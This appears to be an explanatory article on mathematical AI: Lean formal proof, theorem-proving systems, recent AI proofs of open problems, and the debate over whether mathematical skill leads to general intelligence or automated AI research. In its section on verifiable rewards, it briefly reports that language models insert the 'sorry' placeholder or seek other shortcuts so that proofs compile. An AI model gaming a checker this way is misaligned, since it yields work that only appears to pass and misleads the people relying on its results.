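# Does Mathematical AI Lead to Automated AI Research?

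## What are formal proof, mathematical superintelligence and automated AI research?

Mathematical AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems to solve mathematical problems and, above all, to prove theorems. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic and that many people consider the first true AI program (Ju and Dong, 2026, *AI for Mathematics*). Since about 2025 the subject has drawn new interest from several startups and some of the largest AI laboratories, which think that a machine that reasons well enough about mathematics will reason well in general and could take over the research that produces AI systems. Other researchers think this view rests on a mistake about how AI research works.

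### Formal proof and Lean

A proof is an argument that shows why a statement must hold in every case. An October 2026 Indian Express article on AI and mathematics used the example that the sum of two even numbers is even. Trying a few pairs suggests the pattern. The proof shows that it always holds, because each even number is twice a whole number, so their sum is twice the sum of those whole numbers.

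Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language and skip whatever a trained reader can fill in. This usually works, but some errors get through. Ju and Dong describe a 1994 result in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, that later work showed to be wrong, and a 2004 paper in the same journal that was retracted only in 2023, although a counterexample dated from 2006. Referees cannot always verify very long proofs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with a great deal of computer calculation. The *Annals* referees worked on it for years and could not certify all of it.

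Hales turned to formal proof. A formal proof is a proof in a precise language, with nothing left out, so that a computer can check every step. The software that does the checking is a proof assistant, and the one that AI researchers use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The fact about even numbers looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
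    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

In English, it reads: "Here is a theorem named sum_even. Let a and b be natural numbers. Assume that dividing a by 2 leaves remainder 0, and call that assumption ha. Assume the same of b, and call it hb. Then dividing a + b by 2 leaves remainder 0. To prove it, run omega." In the code, everything before "by" is the statement. The proof is "omega", which runs a program included with Lean that proves facts about whole-number arithmetic.

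Omega must produce a complete proof, with every step spelled out, which a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For instance, a proof that p and q both hold is a pair made of a proof of p and a proof of q, and swapping the two gives a proof of "q and p". Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type. In *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code and compare the arrangement to cryptography, where a simple verifier checks a certificate from an untrusted party. A person, omega or a language model can propose a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel rejects bad proofs.

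Formal proofs also build on one another. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026. It still has gaps, and Freer and Subramanian remark that a missing piece of background can take more work to formalize than the theorem that depends on it. For a long time, the main obstacle was labor. Hales's formalization took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. Language models have begun to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, a process called autoformalization.

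### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel guarantees that the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but it can't check whether the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone types "a % 2 = 2" instead of "a % 2 = 0" in the theorem above. No number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 2, so the assumption is never true, and any conclusion follows from it. Lean will accept the theorem, and would also accept it if the conclusion were that a + b is odd.

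Real cases are harder to spot. Freer and Subramanian call the problem specification risk. In one of their examples, Lean's library assigns the value 0 to a derivative that does not exist. This convenience lets some theorems hold without the conditions a textbook would attach, so a reader who does not know the convention can think such a theorem proves more than it does. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, every level of checking, including the strictest, assumes that the formal statement is the right one.

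Mathematicians who work with AI proofs have learned to check the formal statement first. In November 2025 Aristotle, a theorem prover from the startup Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem of Paul Erdős, number 124 on a well-known list. In Nguyễn's (2025) chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within the hour that someone who knew the problem should confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) described the result as a proof of a variant of the problem. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can correctly accept a proof of a variant because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it is given.

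People can guard against this, but doing so takes expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used machine translation for 18 of the formal statements in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of open Erdős problems for testing AI. Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, then compared each translation with the original. Their checking software accepts only a proof of exactly the approved statement, with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

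A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, along with a wrong argument for it. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, and a careless user would have concluded that the original argument was sound. The researchers also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean version. They found that one estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives where the closest Lean theorem requires five, and that elsewhere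 the two use different arguments. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Lean is enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, provided the statement is right, but someone who wants to learn the method from the paper needs a referee to check the written proof.

### Verifiable rewards

AI developers also use the kernel to train models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Suppose a training program gives a language model the statement of sum_even without its proof and collects 100 attempts, of which Lean accepts 3. The program gives those three a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that attempts like the three become more likely. Repeating this with many other statements makes the model better at proving theorems.

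The reward in this example is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it without human judgment. Most kinds of work, such as writing an essay or a business plan, have no such reward. In school mathematics, a program can compare a numerical answer with the known one. Ju and Dong point out that advanced problems mostly ask for proofs, which have no answer key, but that proof assistants can check them.

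A verifiable reward depends on the quality of its checker, however. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing step, and Freer and Subramanian warn that language models will insert it, or look for other shortcuts, to get code that compiles. The training program must therefore reject such proofs, and it must also start from sound statements. Otherwise a model can earn full reward for an uninteresting proof, as it would with the faulty theorem containing "a % 2 = 2".

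### Mathematical superintelligence

The phrase "mathematical superintelligence" comes from Harmonic, which said in a July 2025 press release that it had introduced the concept. It means an AI that is better than humans at mathematics. Harmonic predicts in its mission statement that such an AI would greatly speed up science and engineering, but the statement sets no test for whether a system qualifies. The choice of test would matter, because proving a given statement is only part of what mathematicians do. They also decide which statements are worth proving and invent the concepts needed to prove them. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is a means to those broader ends.

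Mathematical superintelligence is also a narrower goal than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) made this contrast, reporting that Harmonic, unlike its larger competitors, was not aiming for AGI. A system could meet the definition of mathematical superintelligence without being good at biology or running a laboratory.

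### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. That work has several stages, and an AI might be excellent at one and useless at the next. Suppose a team wants a language model to make fewer errors for the same compute, the amount of computation used to train it.

The team begins by choosing an idea, perhaps that removing duplicate web pages from the training text would help. An AI that automated this stage would have to propose ideas, which is easy, and rank them well enough that the team's limited compute goes to the promising ones.

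Then someone writes the code that finds the duplicates and trains a model without them. Automating this step means having an AI write the program from a description of the experiment and debug it until it works.

Next, the team runs the experiments. It trains models of several sizes with and without the duplicates, and adds ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to measure its effect. An AI in charge of this stage would launch the runs, notice when one had crashed and keep to the budget, but the training itself would take as long as before.

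Suppose the error falls by 2 percent. The team then has to work out why. The improvement may have come from removing the duplicates, from a resulting change in the mix of topics in the text, or from a lucky random start for the better model. Automating this step would mean having an AI draw conclusions that hold up when someone repeats the experiment.

Finally, the team decides what to do next, which could be a larger run, a different idea, or a closer look at an odd result. An AI that automated this stage would set the direction of the research, and if it automated all five stages, no person would need to take part.

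Only some AI research can be checked automatically, the way Lean checks proofs. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a trained model's error rate can be measured, but no program can compute whether an idea was worth a month of the team's time.

Automated AI research might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI speeds up the development of its successors, which then speed up the development of theirs. Suppose people need 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and the first generation doubles the pace of research, so its successor takes 6 months. If every later generation is only as useful to researchers as the first, a new one arrives every 6 months, and progress is faster but steady. If each generation instead doubles the pace again, the intervals are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and any number of generations would fit into two years. Real research would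 not follow this series for long, since experiments take time and the remaining improvements may get harder to find. But the example shows that a one-off speed-up has a much weaker effect than a recursive one.

Companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Harmonic writes in a recruiting flyer that it combines theorem proving with the term's promised process, but does not define it. It may mean only that a prover trains on its own accepted proofs, finds harder ones and trains on those. Such a system gets better at proving theorems, but people still design the model and the training method, so its success would not be evidence that AI had begun to do AI research.

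### The claim in three links

The disputed claim runs from theorem proving to automated AI research by way of general intelligence:

1. AI masters mathematical proof.
2. That mastery is general intelligence, or produces it.
3. The resulting system automates AI research.

Carina Hong, who runs the startup Axiom, put the middle link most briefly as *'Math Is AGI'*, which Konrad (2026) used as a headline.

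Any of the three can fail even if the others hold. AI might become superb at proving statements that people give it but never learn to build a new theory. It might master all of mathematics without gaining other skills, much as chess programs have beaten every human player for years but can only play chess. Or a generally intelligent system might exist without speeding up AI research much, if compute rather than thought limits progress.

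Mathematical AI might lead to automated AI research even if it doesn't lead to general intelligence. If the five stages of a project turned out to need mostly mathematics and programming, a system that was narrow in every other respect could carry them out. The companies would then be wrong about AGI but right about automated AI research, which matters most to them. Automated AI research could also come from practice at coding and experiments, with no contribution from theorem proving. A single model that is good at both theorems and AI research is therefore weak evidence that one ability led to the other, because its developer may have trained it hard on each.

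The dispute involves four groups. Harmonic's stated goal is mathematical superintelligence, and it builds Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean. Carina Hong founded Axiom in March 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Who is Carina Hong, the 24-year-old Stanford dropout drawing Big Tech talent*). Axiom wants to build what Thought Economics describes as a "self-improving, superintelligent reasoner", starting with an AI mathematician. The large laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train general-purpose models for which mathematics is one skill among many. The critics mostly accept that AI is becoming very good at proofs, but doubt that this will lead to general intelligence or automated AI research.

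## How good has AI become at proving theorems, and by what method?

By late November 2026, AI systems had proved several statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Some systems search for a proof directly in Lean, so that the software can reject each bad step immediately. The others write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which they may then translate into Lean.

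### Searching for a proof in Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known system that searches for proofs in Lean. It builds them from tactics, which are commands such as omega. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements still to prove. A tactic can finish a goal, replace it with simpler ones, or fail with an error message.

Suppose AlphaProof must prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A language model proposes several tactics. One might be omega, which fails because it cannot reason about n multiplied by itself. Another might be to treat even and odd n separately. Lean accepts this and returns two goals, one for n = 2k and one for n = 2k + 1. For even n, the model proposes multiplying out the expression, which gives 4k² + 2k, and omega then succeeds because 4 and 2 are both even. For odd n, the expression becomes 4k² + 6k + 2, and omega proves that too. No goals remain,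 and the kernel accepts the proof.

A hard theorem may need a long chain of steps with many possible tactics at each, which makes too many combinations to try them all. The model therefore also estimates how many steps remain from each goal, and a search program spends most of its time on the branches with the lowest estimates. If a tactic splits a goal in two, the search uses the estimate for the harder half, because the proof needs both. The design is based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

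AlphaProof trains on the verifiable rewards that the Lean kernel provides. The tactics in an accepted proof become examples to imitate, and the length of the proof corrects the model's estimates. This training requires many statements, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from prose into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but they were still useful because AlphaProof tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it, and disproving a mistranslated statement is good practice. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof applies the same training to a single theorem. It generates many variations, such as special cases and easier versions, and trains on them for days until it succeeds or gives up.

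The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, sets six problems worth 7 points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of them and a companion geometry system solved a fourth. Their 28 points earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. DeepMind's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper in November 2025, according to the timeline on Lean's website.

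Harmonic's Aristotle, which came out a month earlier, uses the same kind of tree search but also plans ahead. A language model first writes a rough proof in prose and breaks it into lemmas, smaller statements that lead to the theorem. To prove that n² + n is even, it might propose the lemmas that n² + n equals n(n + 1) and that the product of two consecutive numbers is even. Aristotle translates each lemma into Lean and searches for its proof. If the search fails, the language model revises the plan based on which lemmas were proved and which were not. Choosing the right lemmas can greatly shorten the search, and the only risk is wasting time on wrong ones.

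Harmonic's system, Aristotle, uses a separate module for geometry. The module applies fixed rules about angles, lengths and circles to derive everything it can from a figure, and when it gets stuck, a model suggests an extra point to draw. Harmonic reported that Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

### Writing a proof in prose

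A general language model can write the proof "n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is even" in a second or so. It can also cite any theorem in the literature, even if nobody has formalized it in Lean. But no kernel checks a proof written in ordinary language, so the system needs another way to catch mistakes.

Aletheia, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, uses that model both to write proofs and to check them. A generator writes a complete proof, and a verifier, which is the same model with different instructions, looks for errors. If the verifier finds a gap that looks repairable, a reviser fixes it and the verifier checks the proof again. If the argument seems hopeless, the generator starts over. After a set number of failed attempts, Aletheia reports that it did not find a solution.

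Aletheia's verifier is much weaker than Lean's kernel. DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and mathematicians graded 200 of the answers the verifier had accepted. They found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that Erdős plainly did not intend, such as one that makes the problem trivial. For 8 of the remaining 13, the answer was already in the literature.

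Many recent results combine the two methods. A general model finds the argument in prose, and the same model or another then writes it in Lean. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that AI proofs of open conjectures now often come with a Lean version.

Translating a written proof into Lean still takes much more work when the background it relies on has not been formalized. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Formalizing the standard reference works would make later proofs easier to translate. Axiom has worked on formalizing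 one of the largest, the Stacks Project, an online algebraic geometry textbook thousands of pages long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in a project of about 13 million lines, working largely on its own for 11 days, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs written in prose rather than Lean. OpenAI's model scored 35 of 42 points. It responded "no answer" to the hardest problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, saw that as progress in itself because invented proofs waste readers' time (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*).

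Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a test closer to research, First Proof, made up of ten lemmas from their own unpublished work. They tried publicly available models, which confidently offered proofs of all ten, but experts accepted only two, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's internal model did better. The company at first thought six of its proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. Aletheia offered proofs for six problems and none for the other four, and a majority of the experts DeepMind consulted accepted all six.

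OpenAI had reason to be careful with claims about open problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, one of its vice-presidents, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Unlike those solutions, the unit-distance result of May 2026 was new.

Ten more followed at the start of August, from a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions and the first construction of a non-sofic group. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a sofic group is roughly one that finite objects can approximate as closely as one likes. Nobody had known whether every group was sofic. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens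 (the units of text that a model processes) needed to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total.

The Navier–Stokes proof of September 8 cost far more. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives spoke of "millions of dollars". The proof shows that the equations can predict a fluid reaching infinite speed from a smooth start. Its example is a shrinking, stretching vortex that starts from rest under a smooth outside force. This is one of the versions of the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers its $1 million Millennium Prize. The proof leaves open whether the same can happen with no outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and message one another. They reached the proof 88 hours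 after the first agents started, having written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to put it into Lean.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to the question of which problems computers can solve approximately, and a proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

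On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, along with a proof of a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming one of these hypotheses would now be unconditional. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

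Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, differ. The standard example of the difference is the permanent of a table of numbers, which is in VNP and resembles the determinant from school algebra, which is in VP. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms. A well-known shortcut still computes the determinant quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no such shortcut, which would mean that VP is smaller than VNP. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic's proof came out about six hours before OpenAI's and that the two take different approaches. OpenAI added nine more papers the next day, including a claimed exact answer to how fast the number of steps needed to multiply matrices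 must grow with their size.

### When Lean accepts a proof that nobody has read

Lean has accepted proofs of the Navier–Stokes result, the Riemann hypothesis and both versions of VP versus VNP. The evidence that Lean checked the right statement is much stronger for some of these than for others.

It is strongest for the Riemann hypothesis. People had written and vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis long before anyone had a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how he compiled all 175,187 files and ran several proof checkers, one of which, nanoda, accepted the proof in under 28 minutes. Other people had written these checkers independently of Lean's kernel, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur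 in the others. The day after the announcement, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof and declared "full confidence" in the result (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Anthropic's VP versus VNP proof has also passed three independent checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The doubt here is whether the Lean statements match the claims in the accompanying paper. Anthropic disclosed that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", and that only AI readers had judged the match. The statements may match the claims, and a specialist could probably confirm this much faster than reading the 70-page paper. Until specialists report doing so, "verified in Lean" is a weaker claim for this result than for the Riemann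 hypothesis.

The October manuscripts have been checked less thoroughly. Many have Lean versions, but OpenAI has said that the others may contain errors. The panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quoted the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink, who doubted that anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper, "certainly not on the human side". Bastounis and colleagues later found mismatches between that paper and its Lean version, as described in the previous section.

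Nobody could read the Riemann proof in its original form, and Alpöge himself wrote that he had not mastered all the mathematics in it. Within a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and readable explanations had begun to appear, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). At the end of November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as open. This is little evidence about whether the proof is right, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize.

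Mathematicians could follow the AI's 18-page unit-distance proof, and within months they had used its ideas in at least five further papers. One of these disproves another famous conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. The Navier–Stokes episode made Terence Tao worry that answers might come without such ideas. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, he also complains that companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed, although dead ends often lead to later discoveries.

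### What people still supplied

People chose the problems, and that choice can matter a lot. After OpenAI's August announcement, users got two models that were already public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove that non-sofic groups exist. thezvi concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking the right question. The announcement may also have helped, since users already knew that a proof existed and which answer to aim for.

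A rumor gave OpenAI a similar hint in September. After hearing that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, its staff set agents to work on all the open ones. The staff shaped the agents' mathematical results by deciding what 10,000 of them would work on. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they assigned different groups to prove and to disprove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth. They also assigned easier problems, and about 100 agents solved one of these by showing that a fluid without friction or outside force can reach infinite speed. The staff judged from this that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the frictionless solution to work from. Later they collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the rest.

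The rumor turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had proved a related result about frictionless fluids. They too followed a human plan, an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and spent nearly a year on it with AI help before it worked. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's models benefited from drafts that the pair stored in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies accessing their data for the proof, but says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

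For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the general direction and worked on it with Claude from early October until mid-November. Alpöge credits Claude with a specific idea for one of the proof's main constructions, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), and writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". This account only partly fits the future Tao pictured in June, in which people would take the creative parts of mathematics and AI most of the technical work, as quoted in Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*.

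OpenAI's October release would be the clearest case of AI working alone, if the company's account is accurate. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It has not published the prompts, which may have included good hints as well as the problems. Hints would make the results much weaker evidence that the model can work alone. The model is also not available to outsiders. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can repeat the results.

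Most mathematicians who use AI describe a smaller role for it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* counted acknowledgments in new mathematics preprints and found that 25 percent mentioned AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. Only 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### How often the models fail

Companies announce the problems they solve but seldom report how many they tried and failed to solve. OpenAI called the ten August results "a selection" and did not publish a total. Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each. The $2,000 was the cost of finding the ten solutions, so the cost per solved problem, including failures, must be higher by an unknown amount.

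In its September effort, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, less than half of them on Navier–Stokes. The rest of the work produced the result on frictionless fluids and no other solution that OpenAI reported at the time. OpenAI moved agents off the other problems partway through, so their failure there is weak evidence about how hard those problems are for AI.

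The first large count came in October, when OpenAI published 372 families of results from roughly 4,000 problems it had posed, or about one family for every eleven problems. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI released only the results it considered significant enough, or lower, if some of the proofs without Lean versions are wrong. Even 9 percent would be extraordinary if people had tried and failed to solve these problems, but the count doesn't measure how hard they were.

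FrontierMath Erdős, the set of open problems for which Bloom checked formal statements, avoids the trouble with selection because it fixes the problems in advance and accepts only proofs in Lean. Its weakness, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that a model can fail either because it has no idea how to solve a problem or because it cannot formalize a good proof. A model that found the 18-page unit-distance proof but gave up partway through its 1.2-million-line formalization would score the same as one that found nothing.

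## Why do laboratories and startups expect mathematics to lead to general intelligence?

Investors put large sums into mathematical AI before it had settled any famous open problem. According to Ngo, Axiom raised $64 million in September 2025, six months after Carina Hong founded it. Thought Economics reports a valuation of $300 million in that round. Konrad reports that by April 2026 Axiom had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins led Harmonic's $100 million Series B round.

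Few customers pay for theorems, so these valuations depend on mathematical skill carrying over to other work. Some founders and researchers expect it to lead to general intelligence. They argue that mathematics is the purest form of reasoning, and that a model can train past the human level because computers can check proofs. Since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some have added that a machine able to do the hardest intellectual work must be able to do the rest.

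### Mathematics as pure reasoning

Christian Szegedy worked on machine learning and theorem proving at Google. His paper *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is probably the fullest argument that mathematics leads to general intelligence. He proposed an AI that would learn to read ordinary mathematics and translate it into formal proofs. In a July 2019 draft, he predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade, and that building a superhuman mathematician first would be the best route.

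He begins by defining mathematics very broadly, as whatever a person can specify precisely, the way one would for a computer program. Under this definition, checking that a program never crashes is a mathematical task, and so is working out what a theory of physics predicts, if someone has written down all the premises. Reasoning about programs or physics then follows the same rules of logic as reasoning about numbers.

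From this Szegedy derives a test for general intelligence. If a system could learn to reason in virtually any field of mathematics, he would consider it a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence. Excelling in one field would not be enough, because each has its own style of argument and its own intuitions. He thinks a system that passed could probably handle all the sciences too, "once they are formalized precisely".

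The plan depends on translating written mathematics into formal mathematics. A system that knew only formal mathematics would have few statements to practice on, because people have formalized so little. It might also invent its own definitions and produce what Szegedy calls "alien mathematics" that nobody could decipher. And someone would have to formalize each new subject by hand before the system could work on it. A system that could translate would avoid these problems. Szegedy also expected translation and reasoning to improve each other, since better reasoning would fill larger gaps in written proofs and better translation would supply more statements to learn from.

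Much of what Szegedy predicted has happened. He expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to posing questions and giving general direction, which is roughly what Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's staff did for Navier–Stokes.

The weak point of Szegedy's argument is its condition that a science must first be formalized precisely. The team described earlier wondered whether removing duplicate web pages would lower a language model's error. To turn this into a theorem, someone would have to define the text of the web, the training process and the questions that users will ask. The training process is a program, so it already has a precise definition, but nobody knows how to define the other two except by collecting examples. The team could prove a theorem about a simplified web, but it would have to train some models to find out whether the simplification resembles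 the real one. Szegedy's argument covers reasoning from premises, but in most sciences a large part of the work is finding them.

Szegedy himself worried about a milder form of this problem. He wrote that one way his plan could fail was that the system might formalize much of one field of mathematics and then be unable to move on to another. This form is milder because fields of mathematics at least have precise definitions.

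Human mathematicians also give little reason to expect skill in one field to carry over easily to another. Szegedy notes that they spend years becoming expert in a few fields of mathematics and seldom master more. Even contest mathematics and research mathematics draw on different skills. Carina Hong won a major prize for undergraduate research, but she says in Turing Post's *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?* that she would not have been a top student at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If skill carries over imperfectly between two kinds of mathematics, there is little reason to expect it to carry over easily to chemistry or management.

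Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), extends the point to machines in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He thinks specialized mathematical ability transfers little to other skills in people, and that transfer is usually considerably worse in machine learning. He also expects transfer to weaken as models pass the human level, because further gains will come from finely tuned intuitions about particular fields. He offers these views as impressions, without data, and acknowledges that today's reasoning models may already have gained some of their general ability from training on mathematics.

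Events also haven't followed the order Szegedy planned. He expected a mathematical system to come first and general reasoning to grow out of it. But the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that won gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad were general language models, trained on text of every kind. Their success shows that a general model can become excellent at mathematics, which is nearly the reverse of what Szegedy set out to show.

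### What Axiom means by "Math is AGI"

Hong's three-word slogan sounds like Szegedy's argument. She explained it in 2026 to Matt McIlwain of Madrona, a venture firm that has invested in Axiom from the start. In Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, she calls mathematics "the starting point of reasoning" and describes a route from there to everything else.

Hong's route from mathematics to general intelligence begins with code. She calls mathematics and code "twins", referring to the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and programs, which Lean's checking relies on. An AI that can prove theorems should therefore be able to prove that a program does what its author intended. Reliable software could then control physical machines. After that, she says, "you can go to everything else", but she doesn't explain how.

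Later in the same interview she narrows the claim, saying that mathematical training is generalizable but "not universally, because you can't make a good writer or poet out of it". She argues that a company that wants an AI to verify computer chips could collect data on chips, but such data is commercially valuable and so hard to get, while mathematics is "kind of free". If practice on mathematics carries over to chips and software, Axiom could enter those markets cheaply without data of its own.

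She told Turing Post that she is not trying to build a general system. She pictured all problems as a plate, with easy ones such as 1 + 1 in the middle and the hardest, such as curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or writing a great novel, at different points on the rim. In her picture, AGI would mean enlarging a circle from the middle until it reached the whole rim, while Axiom would rather go straight to one point. "I bet on the specific model," she said. Axiom's position is that a specialist in mathematics could also be very good at a few neighboring tasks, which is a much more modest claim than "Math is AGI".

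Axiom has some evidence for the modest claim. Hong told Madrona, an investor, that Axiom's prover solved 98.93 percent of a benchmark of software verification problems written in Lean, while DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover solved 11 or 12 percent. These are the company's own figures, and they concern a short step, from proofs in Lean about mathematics to proofs in Lean about programs.

The low-scoring theorem provers, DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, also trained on mathematics, so such training does not guarantee success at verifying software. They may simply have been weaker at mathematics than Axiom's system, or Axiom may have done something else that helped with programs. Hong gave only the scores. Axiom could settle this with an ablation, training two copies of one model with the same compute, one on extra theorems and the other on something unrelated, and then comparing how well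 they verify software.

She also described a test in which Axiom's prover verified part of a chip design that was too large for a standard checking tool. The prover scored a perfect 120 on the Putnam Competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. Most of its Putnam solutions took thousands of lines of Lean, but the chip proof took only hundreds. Hong concluded that Axiom could possibly have served this customer without winning at the Putnam. If so, formal proof is useful to chip designers, but the top level of mathematical ability added nothing in this case.

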